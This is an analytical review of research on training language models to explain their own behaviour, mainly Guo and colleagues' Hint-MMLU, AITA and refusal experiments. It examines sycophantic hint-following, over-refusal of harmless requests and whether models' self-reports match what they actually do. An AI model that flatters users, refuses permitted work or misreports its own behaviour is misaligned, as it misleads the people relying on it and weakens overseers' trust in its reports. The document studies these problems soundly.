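Two of the tasks concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The third concerns refusals.

| Task | Input | Cue | Possible answers | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | Exam question | Hint naming an option | A, B, C or D | 8 |
| AITA | Story of a personal conflict | Instruction framing the story in the first or third person | Two verdicts | 4 |
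| Refusal | Harmless or harmful request | Instruction giving the user's role | Refuse or comply | 4 |

Hint-MMLU is the task that Li and colleagues had used, with 12,642 training questions and 1,395 test questions for each model they studied.

AITA is named after the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe something they did and ask strangers to judge it. The model answers "Not the Asshole" or "You're the Asshole". The cue is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. A sycophantic model judges the writer more kindly when the story is in the first person. If the model clears the writer with the cue but condemns them without it, the label is that removing the cue would change the verdict to "You're the Asshole".

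The refusal task combines harmless requests that models tend to refuse, from FalseReject, with harmful requests from WildJailbreak. GPT-5 wrote the system prompts. One describes the user as an assistant in a homework programme for children, which should make the model more cautious. Another describes a certified sex-education teacher preparing material for adults, which should make it more willing to help. The model writes a free-form reply, and a second language model judges whether it is a refusal. The task is harder than the other two because the model has to predict a property of a whole reply rather than a letter or a fixed verdict.

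Guo and colleagues' method also needs labels that vary, which they describe as its main practical limit. The mixture of requests helped only partly. Cases where the reply would change to a refusal were still so rare that the trained model never learned to predict them, so it effectively chose among three labels on this task.

### What happened to the two scores

With regularisation ($\lambda = 1$), the explanations matched the fine-tuned model's own behaviour (Self) more often than the base model's (Orig) on all three tasks. On questions where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the fine-tuned model 79% of the time on Hint-MMLU, 82% on AITA and 63% on refusals. Without regularisation ($\lambda = 0$), they matched the base model more often.

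Guo and colleagues take Self > Orig as evidence of introspective coupling, in which the model learns to tie its explanations to its own current behaviour rather than merely reproducing fixed training targets. Coupling is their interpretation of the observed gap in scores, and other accounts of the gap could challenge it.

There is a moderate gap between the Self and Orig scores. On Hint-MMLU, the regularised model's Self score was 88%. Its behaviour matched the base model's on about 80% of questions, so the Self and Orig labels can differ on at most about 20%. If its explanations match its own behaviour on 79% of those questions and the base model's on the other 21%, Self leads Orig by at most 12 points. Much of the regularised model's success at explaining the base model comes from questions where the two still behave alike.

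Both scores are far above the untrained model's 14% to 18%. On AITA and refusals, the untrained model scores below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four labels. Results from Li and colleagues on the hint task suggest why. When asked what it would answer without the hint, untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It named the right letter on 96.4% of the questions where removing the hint made no difference, but on only 10.3% of those where it did. A model that ignored the question about the hint and repeated its current answer would show this pattern. Training therefore had to teach the model to give a different answer from the one it would give with the hint in view.

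### The course of training

On Hint-MMLU, Guo and colleagues recorded at every training batch whether the model's ordinary answers matched the base model's, and whether its explanations matched the base labels (Orig) and its own (Self). Without regularisation, the ordinary answers moved sharply away from the base model's within the first 1,000 steps, and Self then fell below Orig. With regularisation, the answers drifted less and the two scores stayed close throughout, with Self gradually rising above Orig.

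Without regularisation, almost all of the drift was in answers to questions that included the hint. A plausible cause is that explanation training shows the model a question with its hint and rewards it for writing the letter it would choose without the hint. The model could start doing the same on ordinary questions and so stop following hints. In the running example, it would then answer B with or without the hint but still predict a change to B, as in its training label.

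This contrast led Guo and colleagues to suspect that coupling depends on the training labels staying mostly true of the model as it trains. In the conference version's abstract, they wrote that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. They dropped "only" from the later abstract, and one of their experiments, which varies the learning rate, is evidence against the stricter claim.

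### Four other models

Guo and colleagues repeated the regularised Hint-MMLU experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each word. For Qwen3-32B they trained LoRA adapters of rank 128, because updating all the weights would have taken too much compute. Self scored higher than Orig on explanation match, content match and both F1 scores for all four models.

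The result therefore holds for more than one model and more than one size, but these replications cover only the hint task and only training with regularisation. The reversal at $\lambda = 0$ and the results on AITA and refusals come from Qwen3-8B alone.

### Did the new behaviour become easier to explain?

A trained model could get a high Self score by becoming simpler. If it stopped following hints, all its own labels would be "unchanged", and it could match them by always predicting no change. Guo and colleagues found that each of the eight labels occurred about as often after training on Hint-MMLU as before. Changed F1 and unchanged F1, measured against the model's own labels, were also both above 88%, which a model that always made the same prediction could not achieve.

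Because behaviour can become more predictable without collapsing, they also trained a second explainer, a fresh copy of the base Qwen3-8B, on labels from the regularised model. It matched those labels on 78.5% of held-out questions, compared with 88% for the regularised model itself, which had not been trained on them.

This control also bears on a less obvious problem, which comes from the way the labels are made. The labels are samples, and a model whose answers have become less random is easier to match. Suppose that, without the hint, the base model answers B 80% of the time and C otherwise. After training, the model answers B 95% of the time. Its favourite answer has not changed, and its explanation always names B. The sampled answers of the two models then differ 23% of the time:

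| Base model's sample | Trained model's sample | Probability | Explanation "B" matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 | Trained model |
| B | C | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | Base model |

The explanation matches the trained model in 83% of these cases (0.19/0.23). That is as high as any of the three published figures, even though the explanations in this example do not track any change of preference. Guo and colleagues do not discuss the possibility that the new labels are merely less random, but their second explainer makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. If it were, a fresh model trained on those labels should have matched them about as well as the regularised model did. The KL penalty also discourages the model from becoming more certain than the base model. However, they describe the second-explainer control only for Qwen3-8B on Hint-MMLU, and the refusal task has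 the most randomness.

### How much of the drift is noise?

Guo and colleagues report McNemar's test and 95% bootstrap intervals, which estimate how much a score would vary with a different set of test questions. Neither measures how often two runs of the base model would disagree on the same questions, and the paper does not report this noise floor.

The missing figure affects the size of the result more than its direction. Noise that favours neither score pulls the share of matches with the model's own behaviour toward 50%. Suppose sampling noise and errors by the judging model caused half of the disagreements on the refusal task. If the explanations split evenly on those, they would have to match the model's own behaviour in 76% of the rest to produce the reported 63%. The weak refusal result could therefore reflect either weak coupling or noisy labels.

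### Close calls

The model may decide close cases the same way when it answers and when it explains, without using any information about itself. Guo and colleagues do not test this possibility, and none of these controls rules it out.

For example, the base model might barely prefer B to C on a chemistry question without the hint, and a slight change to the weights during training might make it barely prefer C. When asked what would happen without the hint, the trained model decides that C looks right and predicts that its answer would change to C. This explanation is true of the trained model and false of the base model. But the trained model has considered only the chemistry, and its explanation is accurate because the same slight preference determines its actual answer without the hint.

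A simple model shows how strongly the two outputs would have to move together. Let $u$ be the base model's lean on a two-way choice, positive for B and negative for C. Training adds a shift $X$ to the lean behind the ordinary answer and a shift $Y$ to the lean behind the explanation. Assume that the shifts are small compared with the spread of leans across questions, and that they are normally distributed around zero with equal variance and correlation $\rho$. An answer flips if $u$ lies between zero and $-X$, and the explanation follows if $u$ also lies between zero and $-Y$. When the answer has flipped, the explanation matches the new answer with probability

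$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

| Correlation of the two shifts | Explanations that match the new answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.73 | 63% |
| 0.91 | 79% |
| 0.94 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% |

If the shifts were unrelated, the explanations would mostly stay with the base model, and Orig would be higher than Self. Self exceeds Orig once the correlation passes 0.5. Producing the published figures would require correlations between about 0.7 and 0.95. These are high but not surprising for two outputs that depend on the same weights and knowledge of the question. The calculation leaves out sampling noise and treats each label as a single choice, so these figures are rough. It still shows that a gap between Self and Orig can arise without a separate process for monitoring behaviour.

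The existing controls bear on this account to different degrees:

- The check for collapsed behaviour does not address it, because close calls can go either way and leave the mix of labels unchanged.
- The second explainer does not help much either. It began with the base model's preferences and not those of the regularised model, so it should do worse on the close calls under either account.
- The separate F1 scores are more informative. Self was higher than Orig on whether the answer would change as well as on the letter, so a shared view of the right answer is not enough. Shared confidence might be. If a model mainly follows hints when it is unsure, a small change in its confidence could alter both its reaction to the hint and its prediction of that reaction.
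- The reversal at $\lambda = 0$ shows that using the same weights for both jobs does not guarantee coupling. But the drift in that run was mostly in how the model reacted to hints. A common view of the questions would not carry that kind of change into the explanations, so the reversal fits the close-call account too.

A better test would change how a model responds to hints without changing how it answers when there is no hint, and check whether its explanations change to match. Guo and colleagues come closer to this when they add other training data that shift the model's behaviour. They also intervene on the model's activations to look directly for shared computation. In the main experiment, they could sort the disagreements by how confident the base model had been. If the 79% came entirely from questions on which it was nearly undecided, the result would be weak evidence about how explanations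 respond to larger changes in behaviour.

### What "introspection" means here

Even if the close-call account is right, an explanation that changes with the model's own preferences is more useful for predicting the model than one that repeats an old label. Whether it counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues distinguish theories that require a system to represent its own internal states from theories that set an easier standard. One of the easier theories holds that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A model that works out the chemistry to predict its own answer is doing something similar.

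Singh and colleagues make a related point about earlier experiments in which models predicted their own outputs. A model could succeed by self-simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reading off whatever it was asked about. This meets their condition of privileged access, because it uses information that an outsider lacks, but not their second condition, that the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing. They add that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability. These arguments also apply to introspective coupling, because a model that simulates its answer without the hint would describe its current behaviour, not its predecessor's.

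Guo and colleagues use "introspection" to mean explanations that match the model's own outputs, and say they are not claiming metacognitive awareness or complete access to internal computations. They also acknowledge that their questions follow a fixed template and that they have not shown that training on one domain carries over to another.

They claim evidence for a "potentially stronger version of privileged access", because the model describes its own behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to describe. The test is demanding in one respect, since no training label told the model how its answers had changed. But comparing Self with Orig shows how accurately one explainer describes two models, and testing privileged access requires comparing two explainers of the same model. This experiment makes that comparison only once, on one task, where the second explainer scored 78.5%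 against 88%.

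## Experiments that vary one training choice at a time

The main experiments compared only two regularisation weights, 0 and 1. To find out when Self exceeds Orig, Guo and colleagues also ran five sweeps, each a series of training runs that differ in one setting. They varied the regularisation weight, the accuracy of the explanation labels, the model that supplied the labels, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the rank of a LoRA adapter. In all five sweeps, they trained Qwen3-8B and used Hint-MMLU.

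They hypothesize that coupling depends on label–self agreement, the share of explanation labels in use at a given training step that are true of the model at that step. To see why this could matter, suppose the base model's labels are still true of the current model on 80% of questions. The model can then match 80% of its labels by reporting its current behaviour. To match the other 20%, it would have to reconstruct how it used to answer, which is hard to learn and harder to apply to new questions. As the labels become less accurate, reporting current behaviour matches fewer of them, so training reinforces it less.

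### Regularisation weight

In the λ sweep, Guo and colleagues keep the base model's labels and change only λ, the weight of the KL penalty. As λ rises, the model's ordinary answers stay closer to the base model's, and Self rises too. Self overtakes Orig at a λ of about 0.005 and stays higher at every larger value they tried.

In the earlier example of a model that gave B a probability of 90% and came to prefer C, the penalty was 0.45 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.005 it is only about 0.002, roughly a fiftieth of the cross-entropy on an explanation that the model already gives a probability of 90%. A penalty this small can stop the drift, probably because the drift is a side effect and the explanation labels never reward a change in the ordinary answers.

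A nonzero λ also mixes ordinary questions with questions about the hint during training, so the model may learn to distinguish the two. This alone could stop it from ignoring hints on ordinary questions, which was the main form of drift in the unregularised run.

The λ sweep also does not show whether the model has to stay close to the base model or to its training labels, because the labels come from the base model. During training, behavioural match settled at about 86% with λ = 1 and fell to about 54% with λ = 0. Label–self agreement must have been at least as high as behavioural match in each run, since two models that behave alike always get the same label.

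### Label–self agreement

To separate the two kinds of closeness, Guo and colleagues replaced the base model's labels with labels rebuilt at every training step from the current model's behaviour. Each question gets the label that is true of the current model with probability $\nu$, and a randomly chosen wrong label otherwise. The KL penalty still pulls the model's ordinary answers toward the base model's.

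Suppose that $\nu$ is 0.7 and that the question from the running example comes up four times during training:

| Training step | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | True label at this step | Label used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | would change to B | would change to B |
| 500 | B | B | would remain unchanged from B | would remain unchanged from B |
| 1,000 | B | B | would remain unchanged from B | would change to D |
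| 1,500 | A | C | would change to C | would change to C |

The label at step 1,000 is a random error, as are three in ten labels on average. The base model's label, "would change to B", is true only at step 1 and is not used afterward.

Self exceeds Orig when $\nu$ is 0.7 or more, and both scores collapse when it is 0.6 or less. Behavioural match with the base model stays near 50% at every value of $\nu$, so these models differ from the base model about as much as the unregularised one does. Guo and colleagues conclude that staying close to the labels matters more than staying close to the base model.

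The conclusion is sound within its limits, but the gap between Self and Orig means less here than in the main experiment, where Self exceeded Orig even though every label described the base model. Most labels in this sweep describe the current model, so training on them is close to rewarding agreement directly. A model that learns anything from such labels will describe itself better than it describes a base model from which it now differs greatly. The more informative results are that the explanations still worked with 30% wrong labels and failed at 40%.

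The failure at 40% is odd, because the labels still contain plenty of information. At $\nu = 0.6$, the true label comes up 60% of the time. Even if the errors were spread over only three alternatives, each would come up about 13% of the time, so a learner that averaged over many questions would still settle on the true label. The collapse therefore probably reflects how well this particular training run coped with noise. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, five times their usual one. They explain in a footnote that at the usual rate, noisy labels did little harm to the explanations even at low $\nu$, so the sweep could not distinguish between levels of agreement. They therefore found the threshold of 0.7 at a learning rate they had chosen because it makes noise harmful.

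### Labels from another model

In the next sweep, Guo and colleagues returned to fixed labels and replaced a growing share of Qwen's labels with ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, up to 100%. The KL penalty still pulled the ordinary answers toward the original Qwen's. The two models' labels agree on only 53% of questions.

Llama's labels hardly affected how the model behaved. Its behavioural match stayed near 80% with the base Qwen and near 55% with Llama in every mixture. Self was higher than Orig in every mixture, and also higher than the match with Llama's labels. But the explanations got worse, as Self fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's.

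The 69% is still more than imitation would give. If the model had learned to reproduce Llama's labels perfectly, its Self score would have equalled the agreement between those labels and its own behaviour, which is 55% or somewhat more judging by behavioural match. So the explanations must contain something that came from Qwen. Guo and colleagues count this as further evidence of privileged access. An explanation that assumes less is that Qwen learned from Llama's labels to give the answer it would choose without the hint, and then found that answer by working from the new question itself. Qwen could not easily predict Llama's particular mistakes on questions it had never seen, so it would fall back on its own answers.

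This sweep appears to contradict the previous one. If coupling requires label–self agreement of about 0.7, it should have disappeared once Llama's share of the labels, $m$, passed about 0.64, because the labels are true of the base Qwen on a fraction $1 - 0.47m$ of questions. Yet the gap was still there at $m = 1$, when Llama supplied all the labels.

The difference in learning rate probably explains most of the conflict, since the Llama runs used the usual rate, at which noisy labels do little harm. The kind of error also matters. In the $\nu$ sweep, a wrong label is arbitrary and changes from step to step. A Llama label that is wrong about Qwen is still a competent model's answer to the same exam question, and it can be half right. If Qwen would change to B and Llama would stay at B, training on Llama's label still teaches Qwen the correct letter. Llama labels with 53% agreement can therefore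 be more useful than labels with 60% agreement and random errors, and the 0.7 minimum does not apply to every label source and learning rate.

### Learning rate

Guo and colleagues trained on the base model's labels at six learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. At the lowest rate, there is no gap between Self and Orig. The usual rate, $10^{-5}$, generally gives the best scores. As the rate rises further, both fall, but Orig falls faster, so the gap widens. Behavioural match also falls and stays close to Orig, so the gap is widest where the explanations are least accurate.

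Guo and colleagues say this is evidence against their hypothesis. At high rates, the model moves far from the base model that supplied the labels, so label–self agreement should be low and the gap should disappear. They suggest that a high rate might push the model to produce explanations with the mechanisms it already uses for answers, but they did not test this.

Part of the widening is arithmetic, because the gap grows with the share of labels that training changes. If the split stayed at the main experiment's 79% to 21%, raising that share from 20% to 40% would double the gap from 11.6 to 23.2 points.

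The direction of the gap is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the unregularised model had also drifted far, mostly in how it reacted to hints, yet its explanations agreed more with the base model's behaviour than with its own. The kind of drift may matter more than the amount. At a high learning rate with the penalty in place, training may also change which answers the model treats as correct, and its explanations would change in the same way. Reporting drift separately for questions with and without the hint, at each learning rate, would test this.

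The lack of a gap between Self and Orig at the lowest rate is weak evidence because the answers are sampled. Suppose two runs of the same model give different labels on 8% of questions, and training at this rate changes another 2%. On about 1,400 test questions, that is 112 disagreements from noise, which split evenly on average, and 28 from training. If 79% of those 28 favour the current model, Self leads Orig by 16 questions, but chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 11. The lead would be hard to see even if the model described itself as consistently as in the main experiment.

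### Adapter rank

Guo and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 32, 64, 80, 96, 128 and 256, again with regularisation. The ordinary answers drifted at every rank, though less than when the team updated all the weights. The gap was absent or slightly negative up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and widened steadily up to rank 256.

This result also counts against the hypothesis. The small adapters kept the model closer to the base model, so more of their labels stayed true, yet Self did not gain an advantage. Guo and colleagues conclude that some other factor must contribute. The point about noise also applies here, because sampling accounts for a larger share of the measured drift when the real drift is smaller.

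Limited adapter capacity is an unlikely cause. The training set contains about 12,600 labels with eight possible values each, or about 38,000 bits of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, has about 3 million trainable parameters. The study also found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

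The rank sweep may partly be a learning-rate sweep in disguise. LoRA scales the product of its thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, before adding it to the original weights $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms. Thinking Machines show that the expected first update to each term does not depend on the rank. With a fixed $\alpha$, dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so training begins the same way at every rank. Guo and colleagues instead set $\alpha = r$, which cancels the division. The expected first update is then proportional to the rank, so it is eight times as large at rank 256 as at rank 32.

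Other experiments suggest that this matters in practice, although by less than a factor of eight. When Thinking Machines held $\alpha$ at 32, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) kept $\alpha$ at twice the rank, so the division by rank cancels there too. On mathematics problems, the best rate for Adam, a standard training algorithm, fell from $3\times10^{-4}$ at rank 32 to $10^{-4}$ at rank 256. A larger learning rate can make up for much of a smaller scaling factor. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a high-rank adapter with $\alpha = 16$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ scored 76.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 76.6% for $\alpha = 256$ and a rate of $10^{-4}$.

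Thinking Machines also found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. If the small adapters were trained at a rate suited to full fine-tuning, they may have barely changed and so shown no visible gap, like the full model at $5\times10^{-6}$. Training a rank-64 adapter at several higher rates would test this. If the gap appeared, then the low rank was not what had prevented it.

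### The hypothesis against the five sweeps

The table compares the runs with the prediction that Self exceeds Orig when label–self agreement is above roughly 0.7.

| Run | Behavioural match with base model | Label–self agreement | Self above Orig? | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 54% during training | At least 54% | No | Yes, if agreement is below 70% |
| λ = 1 | 86% during training | At least 86% | Yes | Yes |
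| $\nu$ of 0.7 or more | About 50% | 70% or more | Yes | Yes |
| $\nu$ of 0.6 or less | About 50% | 60% or less | No, both collapse | Yes |
| Llama labels only | About 80% | Around 55% or somewhat more | Yes | No |
| LoRA rank 80 or less | Higher than with full fine-tuning | High | No | No |
| Lowest learning rate | Highest of the six | High | No | No |
| Highest learning rate | Lowest of the six | Low | Yes, by the most | No |

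The prediction fails in both directions. Noise may explain the two cases in which agreement was high but no gap appeared. It does not explain why the gap persisted with Llama's labels or grew at high learning rates. The latter two results are the reason to doubt the "only when" in the conference abstract. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

Label accuracy affects the quality of the explanations, since Self fell by 19 points with Llama's labels and collapsed with enough random errors at a high learning rate. Whether Self or Orig is higher seems to depend on other things too, probably including what kind of behaviour has drifted.

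### Other models and other labels

Few other studies score explanations against both versions of a model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) comes closest, but it holds the training recipe fixed and changes the model. Blandfort and Pawar measured how strongly four models lean toward answering "yes". For each kind of behaviour, "yes" endorses the behaviour in some questions and "no" endorses it in others. The lean is how much more often the model endorses the behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes". They then trained LoRA adapters to predict how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes", using the rates they had measured before training.

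On 40 kinds of behaviour held out of training, they correlated the trained model's predictions with its behaviour after training and, separately, with its behaviour before training. These correlations are rough counterparts of Self and Orig. Drift is the average change in the lean, on a scale where 1 is 100 percentage points.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour | Correlation with earlier behaviour | Drift |
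|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The same recipe produced a clear lead for the current model in Llama, a lead for the earlier one in Qwen and practically no difference in the other two. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but these figures support that description more strongly for Qwen. Llama drifted most and had the widest lead for the current model, which fits the pattern in the learning-rate sweep, but Qwen drifted second most and had the opposite result. Correlations ignore any shift that is equal across all kinds of behaviour, so they can miss some of what training changed. Still, the results suggest that the order of Self and Orig does not depend on the training settings alone.

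Blandfort and Pawar also varied what the labels described. Training on properties of a single reply, such as its second word, raised Llama's accuracy on new questions of that type from 45.8% to 73.6%. But its descriptions of how it behaves across many situations barely improved, with an average correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues by contrast that labels should be kept current. The model is asked about its own internals, such as which expert (one of the alternative parts of a mixture-of-experts layer) ranked highest for a given word. An outdated label describes a state that no longer occurs when the model processes the text. Geiping argues that the model can fit such a label only by guessing from the context, so training on it teaches guessing. The method therefore takes each label from the same pass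 through the network that training uses to compute the error. Where labels had changed during training, the trained models mostly reported the current one.

That experiment used only fresh labels, so it does not show that old ones would have failed. The Hint-MMLU results contradict the strongest form of the argument, since training on labels of the base model did produce explanations that fit the current model better. This may be because the argument treats labels one at a time. When most old labels in a dataset are still true, reporting the current state remains a good way to fit them. This reasoning is weaker for Geiping's questions, where a good share of the labels changed in most tasks. Context is also a poor guide there. In the main test model, guessing the most common expert for each word and layer was right 19% of the time, while a model trained only on that question reached 70.5%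 in free conversation.

The choice of which layers to train may also matter. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness scores despite making good decisions. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern when training could modify its later layers. The paper presents the link between the two findings as speculative. Still, the possible link is a reason to repeat the sweeps on a larger model, because most of the evidence on training settings comes from an 8-billion-parameter model.

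### Choosing settings in practice

Anyone training a model to explain itself wants a high Self score. The gap between Self and Orig is useful for research but a poor target for tuning, because raising the learning rate widens the gap while making the explanations worse. On Hint-MMLU, a moderate learning rate with some behavioural regularisation worked best. Once the penalty weight passed 0.005, its exact value had little effect on the sign of the gap.

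Borrowing labels from a similar model is possible but saves little on a task like this. Making Qwen's own labels takes two short runs for each of about 12,600 questions, and training on them gives a Self score 19 points higher than training on Llama's. Borrowing makes more sense when each label requires a long or expensive run. The sweeps do not show how similar the other model has to be, because they include only one other model.

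The thresholds of 0.005, 0.7 and rank 96 are unlikely to carry over to other settings, because they all come from one model, one task and one fixed form of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most work on training models to explain their behaviour uses planted hints, so other studies give little indication of whether the same values would suit explanations of, for example, refusals. The rank sweep does not show that the method cannot work with a rank-32 adapter, so someone using one should try higher learning rates and compute Self directly.

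Changing one setting at a time also hides interactions between settings, and the sweeps already show signs of two. The learning rate seems to determine how much noisy labels hurt, and may determine which adapter ranks show a gap. Training with every combination of three learning rates and three values of $\nu$ would test the first interaction directly. The nine runs would take roughly 150 GPU-hours, at eight hours on two GPUs each.

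## Experiments that change the model's behaviour after or during explanation training

In the sweeps, the model's ordinary answers changed only as a side effect of training. Other studies change a model's behaviour on purpose, without giving it new explanation labels, and check whether its explanations change too. This is closer to real development, where a model is often trained further after it has been taught a skill.

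### Predicting changed answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Looking Inward*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 30,000 questions about its own answers. One question quotes the prompt "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?" and asks for the second character of the answer the model would give. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning. Training raised its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%.

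They then fine-tuned this model on 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. In their illustration, the country the model would name next changes from Somalia to China, so the correct answer to a question about its second character changes from "o" to "h". On held-out prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

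The model's predictions changed along with its behaviour, but almost two in three were still wrong. If no prediction could match both the old and the new behaviour, 43% matched neither, and 62% of the rest matched the new behaviour.

The new behaviour might have been easier to guess, for example if the model had started naming the same few countries. Binder and colleagues therefore rebalanced the test prompts so that always guessing the most common reply would work equally well for the old and new behaviour. The model's predictions still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results, but GPT-3.5 showed little effect, which they attribute to its weaker general abilities.

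Self-prediction is a simpler task than naming a cause. The model only has to simulate its answer to the quoted prompt, whereas the hint question also requires it to work out how it would answer a different input. Binder and colleagues also had other models predict GPT-4o's answers, but not after GPT-4o's behaviour had changed.

### Invented questions

Guo and colleagues train the new behaviour and the explanations at the same time. They keep the base model's explanation labels and the KL penalty, and add a dataset of only prompts and answers. In one experiment, this dataset consists of "Jabberwocky" questions, which are multiple-choice questions about invented science. In one question, the model must choose which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with options such as Rulven-di and Tilmare-zi. The base model could not have learned the intended answer from its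 earlier training.

The model learned answers to some of these questions but never saw an explanation for any of them. Its explanations matched its own behaviour on 90.5% of the questions whose answers it had learned, and on 79.8% of invented questions it had never seen. A regularised model trained without the invented questions explained the new model's behaviour no better than chance.

The 90.5% is impressive as a transfer of learning, but the model could reach it from memory. If it learned in training that the answer is Tilmare-zi, it can recall that answer when asked what it would say without the hint.

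The unseen questions rule out this kind of recall, but they make part of the explanation easy. With no facts to go on, the model follows the hint. The hint names one of the four options at random, so it matches the model's own choice about a quarter of the time, and removing it changes the answer in the other three quarters. Always predicting a change would be right about 75% of the time on the changed-or-unchanged part. The letter is harder to predict because the model's answers without the hint are spread almost evenly over A to D. The table gives the expected scores of four strategies, assuming that the model always follows the hint and that its own choices are evenly spread.

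| Strategy | Changed or unchanged | Letter | Whole explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a change to a random other letter | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Predict no change from the hinted letter | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pick any letter at random and compare it with the hint | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Find its own answer without the hint and compare it with the hint | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the model follows the hint, it can easily say whether its answer would change without it, but only after finding the answer it would give on its own. Without that answer, it never gets the whole explanation right more than a quarter of the time. The base model, given a few examples in its prompt, got the answer letter right 23.8% of the time because it tended to repeat the hint.

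Guo and colleagues describe the answers to the unseen questions as near random. They must mean random across questions, because no explanation could reach 79.8% if the model picked a letter at random each time it read the same question. Training seems to have left the model with arbitrary but fairly consistent preferences, which its explanations reproduce.

This is good evidence that the explanations draw on the model itself, since knowledge of science could not supply the letter. As with close calls, though, a single preference could produce both the answer and the explanation. The wording of the options could also contain a pattern that another model could learn. Training a different model on the same invented questions would test for that.

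### Data that shift existing behaviour

In a second set of experiments, Guo and colleagues added more realistic data, again without explanations of the resulting behaviour.

| Explanation task | Added data | Expected effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | WildChat, real conversations between users and chatbots | General shift from ordinary post-training |
| Hint-MMLU | Warm responses, conversations that GPT-4o rewrote to be more empathetic | More sycophancy |
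| Refusal | FineWeb, ordinary web text | A shift in no particular direction |
| Refusal | Harmful requests with direct refusals | Blunter refusals than Qwen3-8B's usual long justifications |

All four models drifted from the base model and from a model that had received only explanation training, despite the KL penalty. Each model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the base model's. Each model also explained its own behaviour better than the model trained without the added data did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the explanations had changed with the behaviour and were not accurate only where the behaviour had stayed the same.

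The comparison with the model trained without the added data is weaker evidence than it appears, because two training runs on identical data would also produce somewhat different models, and each might explain itself better than the other could explain it. The second explainer in the main experiment was at a similar disadvantage, even though no added data was involved. A second explanation-only run with a different random seed would show how much of the advantage comes from the added data.

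The warm responses come closest to the test that close calls require, which would change how the model reacts to hints but not which answers it treats as correct. However, explanation match combines both kinds of change. To separate them, one could score only the questions where the model's answer without the hint stayed the same but its reaction to the hint changed.

Guo and colleagues tested two of the four models for damage to general ability. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

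| Benchmark | Base Qwen3-8B | Hint-MMLU and WildChat | Refusal and FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 73.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 55.5 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| Winogrande, commonsense pronouns | 68.1 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 54.5 | 54.8 | 47.8 |

The model trained with WildChat lost little performance, while the one trained with FineWeb lost almost 5 points in mathematics and almost 7 on TruthfulQA. Explanation training may not have caused these losses, since further training on raw web text could plausibly cause them in a chat model by itself. The table doesn't include a model trained on the added data alone, so the two possible causes can't be separated.

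### Preferences that models learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, changed the behaviour first and asked about it afterward. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Macbeth always chooses the option with the higher total

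$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's scaled value on it. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights themselves never appeared in the data.

The researchers then estimated the weights the models had learned by fitting a logistic regression to new choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate sessions, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

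Common sense can't explain this, because random weights are as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. The original models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Attribute weights also describe how the model chooses, so reporting them is closer to naming a cause than predicting a second character is.

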